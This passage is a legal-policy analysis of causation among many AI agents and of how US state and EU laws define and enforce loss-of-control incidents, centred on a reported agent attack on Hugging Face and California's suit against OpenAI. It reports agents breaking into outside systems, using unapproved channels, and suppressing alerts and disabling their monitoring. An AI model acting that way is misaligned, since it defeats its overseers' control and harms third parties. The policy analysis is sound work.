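After a blackout that involves agents from five developers, officials can count the casualties, look up how much computing power went into each model and compare each agent's conduct with its orders. It is much harder to decide whether one developer's model materially contributed to the blackout, as the state definitions require. Officials would have to work out what would have happened without that model's agents, when the remaining agents would have seen different prices and messages and might have behaved differently too.

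### Three agents and one transformer

Suppose three companies each use an agent to manage a factory's electricity, and one evening each agent switches on a 40-megawatt load. The transformer that serves the factories can carry 70 megawatts, which is enough for one load, but any two will destroy it. The transformer burns out, and a nearby hospital loses power.

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one agent had stayed off, the other two would still have drawn 80 megawatts, enough to cause the blackout. Under this test, then, none of the three agents caused it.

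The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test in 1985 that avoids this result. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains, he defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any two of the agents form a sufficient set, because together they overload the transformer. Each is necessary to that set, because the other could not overload the transformer alone. All three agents are therefore causes.

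Neither test measures how much each agent contributed. The Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result, does. Suppose the three agents switch on one at a time, and the whole harm is assigned to the one that overloads the transformer, which is always the second. Each agent is second in two of the six possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each a third of the harm.

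The results change if the loads are 60, 40 and 20 megawatts:

| Agent's load | But-for cause? | Necessary element of a sufficient set? | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 megawatts, like the other two | No | Yes | 1/3 |
| 60 megawatts | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |
| 40 megawatts | No | Yes | 1/6 |
| 20 megawatts | No | Yes | 1/6 |

In the unequal group, the agents drawing 40 and 20 megawatts have the same share, because neither can overload the transformer without the largest agent. An agent's power draw can therefore be a poor measure of its contribution.

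The statutory phrase most resembles the necessary-element test, since something can contribute to a result without being indispensable. But "materially" requires the contribution to be of some minimum size, which the test does not. If 1,000 agents each drew a tenth of a megawatt, any 701 of them would overload the transformer. Every agent would then be a necessary element of some sufficient set, but its Shapley share would be only 0.1%, which a court might well call immaterial. If all the agents ran on one developer's model, the developer could not make that argument, because the definition concerns its deployment of the model, not the part each copy played.

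### A risk in advance and an injury afterwards

Courts developed their causation tests for injuries that had already happened. SB 53 instead defines a risk that a developer's activity "will materially contribute" to harm, which changes the answer for the transformer.

Suppose each of the three 40-megawatt agents has a 10% chance of switching on during a power shortage, independently of the others. The chance that at least two switch on is 2.8%. If one company withdrew its agent, that chance would fall to 1%. Each agent therefore adds substantially to the risk beforehand, although none would be a but-for cause if all three switched on.

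If the agents all react to the same signal, this difference disappears. Suppose all three switch on whenever the price falls below a certain level, which happens in 10% of shortages. The risk is then 10% with or without any one of them. All three developers could leave the blackout out of their risk assessments if they relied on but-for reasoning, but they would have to include it under the necessary-element test.

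After a disaster, officials still have to examine what happened, because developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Officials would probably turn to tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, though its rules would apply only by analogy.

### What courts have done with many contributors

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, because otherwise both might escape liability and the injured man would get nothing. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

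The rule would suit a case where two companies' agents carelessly run commands on a shared database and one of the commands erases it, but nobody knows which. It does not suit the transformer case, because it assumes only one defendant caused the harm. The two hunters were also the only possible culprits, and both were in court, whereas some agents in a large incident may belong to companies that nobody has identified.

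Where the rule does apply, it could help bring out evidence. *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1989) describes it as a way to force defendants to speak, which generally requires that they know more than the claimant. California does not require this. Companies that run agents usually do know more because they hold the logs, and they would have a strong reason to produce those logs if silence made them liable.

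California's substantial factor test suits harms with several causes better. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), a shipyard worker had died of lung cancer after decades of exposure to many companies' asbestos and at least 30 years of smoking about a pack a day. The Supreme Court of California held that a contribution need only be "more than negligible or theoretical". His family did not have to prove whose fibres had started the cancer, only that a company's product had, in reasonable medical probability, contributed substantially to his risk of developing it.

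The jury assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2% of the fault, and the company still owed about $179,000 after other companies' settlements. If courts read "materially" in the same way, the word will exclude very little. New York law is less certain because the original RAISE Act used the phrase "substantial factor" and the amended act doesn't. A court might infer that the new phrase means something different, though the legislature was mostly copying California.

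Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes a scholar's remark that the substantial factor test is "not so much a test as an incantation", and warns that courts may find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it. Each of the 40-megawatt agents fits that description. But if courts required one or the other, none of the three developers would count as having contributed to a blackout that their agents jointly produced, which would be absurd in a law about preventing disasters.

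The vagueness of the test is a more serious problem, because it lets jurors rely on their intuitions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants preferred to assign cause and blame to a human rather than an AI, even when both had done the same thing. A jury might therefore focus on the employee who approved an agent and give too little attention to the agent's part in the harm.

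Market-share liability applies when nobody can trace a harmful product to its maker. About 200 companies made DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage and later linked to cancer in the patients' daughters. Decades later, the daughters could rarely find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

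In 1989, the New York Court of Appeals went further and divided liability by national market share. It did not excuse a company that could prove it hadn't made a particular woman's DES pills, because it based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large. That reasoning is close to the state AI laws, which are also about risk. But sales were a fair measure of risk only because every company's DES was chemically identical. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), the same court refused to divide liability for handguns by market share. According to LexPlug, a site that summarises cases, the guns were not interchangeable and the makers had not all behaved alike.

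Most agents are more like the guns than the DES pills. The closest match to DES would be a case where 200 companies run copies of the same freely available model, and one copy attacks a hospital and leaves no trace of who ran it. Even then, the companies would have given their copies different instructions and tools, so their market shares would be a poor measure of the danger each company had created.

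### When the agents react to one another

Courts can divide responsibility even when causes reinforce each other. In the asbestos case, the evidence was that smoking and asbestos worked "synergistically" to damage the lungs, yet the jury still assigned percentages of responsibility. AI agents differ from asbestos and smoking in that one agent may act only because another has acted.

An agent's contribution can change from helpful to harmful depending on what other agents do. Suppose a battery operator's agent releases power whenever the grid runs short. If it acts alone, it steadies the grid. But if four other agents respond to the same shortage by cutting their power use, the battery's extra power may create a surplus that trips the safety equipment. Market-share liability fails here because the same battery may prevent one blackout and help cause another.

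The Shapley method can account for such reversals, but only if investigators know what every combination of agents would have done. Three agents form eight combinations, counting the one with no agents, and 20 form more than a million. For the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, investigators could only estimate each agent's share from a sample of combinations.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that when a failure spreads through a network of well-behaved agents, it lacks the proximate cause that tort law requires, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for a court to hold someone responsible. This may be too pessimistic about causation, since a court could still find that several agents were substantial factors in the harm. Fault is the greater difficulty. The hunters were careless, and the daughters accused the DES makers of negligence, but if every company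 in a chain took reasonable care, these doctrines give a court no wrongdoer to hold responsible.

### What investigators would need

A log records what an agent did, but causation also depends on what would have happened without the agent. Investigators might find out by rerunning the event in a simulation. Suppose the grid fails in 900 of 1,000 reruns with all five developers' agents, but in only 400 of 1,000 without the smelter's agent. That would be good evidence that the smelter's agent contributed to the risk. The Supreme Court of California accepted proof of contribution to risk in asbestos cases.

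To simulate what happened, investigators would need the exact version of each model, its instructions and tools, and the prices and messages it received. The companies' clocks would also have to agree closely if the agents reacted within seconds. Five companies might hold these records, and one missing set could spoil the simulation.

Before asking for records, the victim has to know which company to ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that Hugging Face had no standard way to use the traffic in the July attack to identify OpenAI as the company responsible and ask it to intervene. The paper proposes a protocol that would let a victim send evidence of an agent's behaviour to the responsible vendor, which would trace the behaviour to the run that produced it. Agents would not have to reveal their operators all the time.

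Existing identifiers often can't show which copy of an agent contributed to a harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that access tokens and keys for online services can help investigators, but that an internet address may not reliably identify one running copy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that two agents from the same release can share a version number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a lasting identifier for each copy and a log of every action, message and handoff between agents.

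Identifying the copy does not establish who was responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal attribution gap": for each act, a court must be able to establish whom the agent acted for and with what authority. For example, if a charging company's agent hires a subcontractor's agent, investigators need a record of what the first agent was allowed to delegate. Without one, each company can claim that the other's agent exceeded its instructions.

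Identifiers also threaten privacy, and attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in China that reveals identities only to a lawfully authorised authority, not to any business. This could protect users while allowing an official investigation, but a victim would depend on the authority to act.

AIUC-1, an industry standard for AI agents, requires companies that adopt it to log the full chain of actions. SB 53's incident-reporting rules do not require this. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it was too early to know whether agent identifiers and similar tools would work at scale.

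### Whether attribution is the right goal

Some harms may not justify tracing each agent's contribution. If agents run by five careful companies cause a blackout by restarting at the same time, the remedy may be to stagger the restarts, which doesn't require working out each company's share of the blame.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depends on culpability, companies may use their agents' autonomy as an excuse. It suggests considering instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws on corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. That would work for a thousand agents run by one company, but less well for agents from 3,000 hospitals with no common owner or budget, unless someone first creates a body that can be held liable for all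 of them.

The case against giving up on attribution is that a company may pay for harm it did not cause. Justice Richardson raised this objection in his dissent from the Supreme Court of California's DES decision. He wrote that a company could owe damages even if it had very probably played no part in the claimant's injury, and that claimants could choose whom to sue. A judge who disagreed with part of New York's decision thought that companies should not be liable if they could prove they had not caused the injury.

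This objection is stronger against penalties than against compensation. The DES rulings divided the cost of injuries between companies and the women they might have harmed, and someone had to bear that cost. A penalty marks a company as a wrongdoer, so officials should have to prove what it did wrong, but they may not need to prove its share of the harm. For example, if a law required companies to keep their agents' logs, officials would not need to determine how much of the blackout a company's agent had caused before penalizing the company for deleting its logs.

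## Who can enforce the definitions and with what penalties

Both state laws penalize developers for breaking particular duties, and losing control of a model isn't one of the breaches. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies to a large frontier developer that does any of these things:

1. It fails to publish or send the state a document that SB 53 requires.
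2. It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework.
3. It fails to report a critical safety incident.
4. It fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

A developer has no duty to report an event that falls outside the definitions of harm, so the definitions matter most to the third breach. They matter least to the fourth, where a court compares the developer's conduct with a document the developer wrote.

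The penalty clause in SB 53 covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but can't fine anyone. Employees can sue over retaliation. Under the full text reproduced by AGORA, once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, which makes such a case easier to win than most. If she wins, the court can also make the developer pay her legal fees.

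### Enforcers and maximum penalties

| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services for missing disclosure statements | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
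| Punishable conduct | The four breaches above | Much the same four breaches, and operating without a disclosure statement | Breaking the AI Act's duties, withholding information or access to a model, or ignoring a request for corrective measures |

Morrison Foerster points out that New York's original act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Large developers must file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and their owners, and renew it every two years. The new office can penalize a developer that fails to file, after a hearing and without going through the Attorney General. New York's act also rules out private lawsuits.

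A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, while 3% of its revenue is $1.2 billion. California's total penalty could rise if a developer commits many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. A court might treat a report filed 30 days late as one violation or as 30.

EU law also comes closer than California's to penalizing a loss of control. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers to mitigate systemic risks, so a provider that negligently leaves a model a way to escape may have broken the law even if its paperwork is complete. In California, the Attorney General would have to find a commitment in the developer's framework that the developer had broken. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider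 that refuses risks a fine.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require annual audits, starting on 1 January 2028. An auditor can compare a developer's conduct with its framework before anything goes wrong, whereas an Attorney General will usually hear of a breach from a journalist, an employee or the developer. The value of the audits will depend on whether auditors see the logs as well as the policies. Because Illinois copied California's definitions, auditors will also have to interpret terms that the law leaves undefined.

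By early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, so only California and the EU could have penalized anyone under these rules. Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Two public disputes in California bear on SB 53, and neither appears to have led to a penalty under it.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.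 The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI responded that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on proxies.

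The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

If the case reached a court, SB 53's exception for false statements that were honest and reasonable could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied. The exception doesn't cover a failure to comply. If the court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would still have broken the law, though the court could reduce the penalty because the mistake was honest.

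The court would also have to decide whether to read an ambiguous framework for or against the developer. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read an unclear penal law in favour of the defendant. The contract rule seems to fit better, because OpenAI chose the words and could have changed them at any time, provided that it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Reading ambiguity in developers' favour would also give them good reason to write ambiguously.

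Developers have some reason to make vague promises in their frameworks. The Attorney General can check a promise to stop a model within 35 seconds of an order, but has almost nothing to check in a promise to take "appropriate" measures. SB 53 penalizes a framework that isn't "compliant", but a compliant framework need only describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, and the act doesn't specify how precise the description must be.

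Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office told *Fortune* it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In response to the Hugging Face breach, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said that his department was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

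The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which defines loss of control. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A section of the Civil Code lets public officials end a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

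SB 53 doesn't appear in the complaint's caption or opening allegations, but the state could still use a violation of it to support the unfair competition claim. California courts treat a breach of almost any other statute as an "unlawful" practice. The allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with "its own internal policies" resemble breaches of SB 53, although an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the published framework.

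The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the figure of more than 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

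A count like this depends on the definition used. If the company regained control of most of these agents quickly and easily, few of the incidents would meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A definition based on disobeying instructions might cover them all. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them, since the loss of control itself is reportable only if somebody is hurt.

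One episode in the complaint looks more reportable than the July breach. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. This comes close to the fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. The agents were apparently doing internal work, so OpenAI would find it hard to invoke the exclusion for evaluations. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported the episode to the emergency office, because such reports are confidential.

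OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement to CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company had worked openly to understand and correct its models' behaviour and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. But in its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also says OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

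Pusateri has a point about the industry, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. That may be a reason to sue more companies, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Enforcing without a definition

Under the older laws, California does not have to settle whether the agents "evaded" anyone's control. In a nuisance case, the court asks whether the defendant has substantially and unreasonably interfered with the public's rights. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it poses to companies, public bodies and people who use the internet. The state can present each loss of control as evidence for that argument without an agreed definition of the term.

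The older laws also offer broader remedies than SB 53, which provides for a penalty but not for a court order to change how a developer works. Under those laws, the state is seeking orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

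If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Penalties for misleading statements could be far higher, because courts can count each statement as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

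OpenAI would struggle to argue that SB 53 has replaced these older laws for AI developers. The act makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and leaves existing remedies in place.

States without a frontier AI law can use similar tools. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general pressed OpenAI for information about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users before California filed its case.

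Nuisance law is uncertain too. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and ended in July, and the company reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. California must therefore persuade the court that OpenAI's testing still threatens a considerable number of people. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law should reach. California's courts held three companies liable for promoting lead paint, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids because it thought the trial court had stretched the law too far.

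A victory for the state might not help anyone apply the evasion clause. The court could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly without considering what it means to evade control, and other developers would know no more about which events to report. The suit came four months after the attack, and the state learned the figure of more than 80 through its own investigation. California can evidently pursue a developer it considers careless without the definition, but it needs a workable one to learn of dangerous failures before it has a reason to sue.

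### Is the evasion clause too vague?

A developer that California penalized for not reporting an evasion could argue that the clause is unconstitutionally vague. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process prevents a state from punishing people under a law whose meaning they have to guess. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a law must give people fair warning of what it prohibits and include standards that prevent arbitrary enforcement.

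The Court is more lenient with laws that regulate business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a local rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court upheld the rule, reasoning that businesses can be expected to study the laws that affect them, that they may be able to ask officials for clarification, and that civil penalties call for less precision than criminal ones. It also held that a business challenging such a law before it is enforced must show that the law is vague in all its applications.

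The evasion clause would almost certainly survive that kind of challenge, because a model that ignores a stop order and copies itself to another company's server has evaded control on any sensible reading. The Court relaxed the requirement in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), when it struck down part of a sentencing law even though that part clearly covered some crimes. But that law lengthened prison terms, whereas SB 53 imposes civil penalties.

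A developer would have a better chance of challenging the definition if it waited for the state to penalize it in a borderline case. Suppose a model leaves its sandbox through a connection that an engineer left open, and 60 people die. The developer doesn't report an evasion because it believes it never had control for the model to evade. Its argument that the law had not warned it would be more serious here, but filing a short, confidential report would have taken very little effort. It would probably have had to report anyway, because a loss of control that causes even one injury is a critical safety incident. "Loss of control" is undefined too, but a court is unlikely to have much sympathy for a developer that didn't report 60 deaths as either an evasion or a loss of control.

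California's position is weaker than New York's in one respect, because a business can more easily get an official clarification in New York, whose office can issue regulations. The Court assumed in *Hoffman Estates* that a business might get such a clarification.

The developer could also argue for a stricter test. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Gorsuch questioned why civil laws should get more lenient treatment when their penalties can be harsher than many criminal penalties. Courts also demand more precision from laws that restrict speech, and SB 53 compels developers to publish their views on risk. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. A developer could compare that requirement to having to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk.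 The comparison is weaker for incident reports, which mostly contain facts and go to the state in confidence.

The clause is therefore probably constitutional. The vagueness argument could still affect its meaning, because courts prefer to interpret an unclear law narrowly rather than strike it down. A judge worried about fair warning might limit "evading" to cases where a model defies an explicit order, despite the legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally.

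### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Congress does not appear to have preempted the state AI laws by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt them.

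An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force needs another legal argument. It could argue that a state may not regulate too much of the commerce in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. However, that ban applied to sales in California, while SB 53 has no express territorial limit. New York's law is safer from this argument because it covers only models with a link to the state.

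California could also let federal rules displace its definitions. SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent" to California's or stricter. A developer can then satisfy California's reporting duty by following the federal standards, but if it chooses them and fails to meet them, it violates SB 53. The federal standards don't have to require a report to California, so state officials might not learn of an incident.

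SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract forbids a developer from disclosing how its model behaved on a military network, the developer may not have to tell California that the model escaped.

A federal law that overrode state AI statutes would remove the evasion clause from state law, but might leave California's case against OpenAI intact. Whether the case survived would depend on whether Congress preempted only laws aimed at AI or also general nuisance and unfair competition laws as applied to AI developers.

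## How the definitions could be rewritten

Even if California wins its case against OpenAI, SB 53 will not clearly require a developer to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Between July and November 2026, lawyers, senators, California's governor and OpenAI proposed new rules relevant to this gap. Whether these proposals are adopted depends partly on who has the power to change each text.

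### Who can change each text

In California, only the legislature, or voters through a ballot initiative, can change what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology's yearly review under section 22757.14 of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers neither term, and the Department can only send the legislature recommendations on the terms it does cover. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly.

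New York's new office could use its rule-making power to define when several events form a single incident and what evading control means. That could settle many of the ambiguities in New York without a vote, but the same words would stay unclear in California. The office could not drop the word "single" or lower the threshold of 50 casualties, because a regulation cannot contradict the statute it implements.

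In Europe, the Code's definition of loss of control is the easiest to change, because the Code can be revised without amending the AI Act. The definitions of systemic risk and serious incident are harder because they are in the Act itself.

### Proposals in California

Arnold and Llerena want loss of control and deception to be "sufficient to trigger reporting" but not necessary. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. It might also have to report an event that nobody could confidently call a loss of control, if the event was unexpected, showed advanced capabilities in a field such as hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach met all three criteria. The word "unexpected" would cause trouble, though, because a developer that had seen its agents use unapproved message boards in May could argue that it expected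 them to do so again in July. Arnold and Llerena would give a regulator limited power to refine the list, partly because some events become less important to report once people understand them.

OpenAI published its own request on 21 August. Engadget reported that it asked California to make developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, no other major AI laboratory had asked for changes to the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often criticised OpenAI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

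OpenAI's wording fits the attack on Hugging Face closely but would miss some similar incidents. An agent that erased a hospital's records without reading them would bypass the hospital's security, but it might not compromise confidential information. An agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring would not affect a third party, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security controls. OpenAI also asked for monitoring rather than reporting, so a developer could watch its models as required, see one break into a bank's systems, and still have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state unless the reporting rules changed too.

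In an executive order on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", in the words of Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). A state agency, advised by four outside experts, delivered an 85-page plan two months later. The plan would extend the disclosure rules to such incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). It would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If a developer refused to contain a dangerous model, the state could order it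 shut down.

The simplest way to widen SB 53's reporting duty would be to delete the last five words of its third kind of critical safety incident, "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Any loss of control would then be reportable. This would partly reverse the legislature's late amendments of 2025, which limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. But the duty would then depend on the phrase "loss of control", which the act doesn't define. OpenAI could still use the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to argue that it never lost control of its agents, if it had been able to stop them easily.

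*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) also calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It counts triage, or how officials sort incoming reports, among the early choices that will shape the law for years.

Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

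### Proposals in Congress

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has the broadest definition. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes any incident that involves "a loss-of-control scenario", even if nobody is hurt. It also includes threats to critical infrastructure and a significant erosion of civil liberties. Because the bill counts ordinary disobedience as loss of control, it could cover a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answers short. The secretary in charge could propose a new definition of the advanced systems the bill covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

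In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that relied less on definitions. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care" under which developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps and could send in government auditors. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

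Courts are used to the word "reasonable", and a duty of care would let them judge a developer's precautions without deciding whether a model had evaded anyone. Officials would not learn about near misses from that duty alone. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. One Senate aide gave AI-designed biological and nuclear weapons as examples, and Senator Ted Cruz described his aims in similar terms. If the final list of risks included loss of control, a general duty to be reasonable could replace the evasion clause. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, so the bill may never become law.

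*The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House text from July, weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of each. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of loss of control.

In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition cites "this summer’s wave of multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason to act. The coalition asks for binding standards set by the government and independent audits, but not for any rule about groups of agents.

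### Where the proposals differ

| Proposal | Must harm happen first? | One model or several? | Fixed list or discretion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | No | Not specified | A regulator refines the list within narrow limits |
| OpenAI's request | No, if the conduct "could" cause a breach | "Frontier models", with no rule for groups | Fixed description |
| California's recommendations | No, for incidents like the Hugging Face breach | No rule for groups in the governor's summary | The state sets baseline standards |
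| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | "An artificial intelligence system" | Fixed list |
| Senate duty of care | No | Not settled in September | The commerce secretary and the courts |

The proposals largely agree that officials shouldn't have to wait for a disaster. They disagree about how much discretion officials should have, and the states' experience favours Arnold and Llerena. A legislature that wrote a fixed list after the Hugging Face breach would probably describe that breach, as OpenAI's request does, and the next failure may look different. But a developer needs to know its duties before it can be penalized for breaking them, so discretion works best when the law sets a clear minimum and the regulator can add to it.

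California's recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cover what companies must do with "their models". A company could meet all of them and still have no duty to consider what its agents do in combination with another company's.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is only an illustration of how a legislature could deal with groups of agents. No legislature or agency has proposed it.

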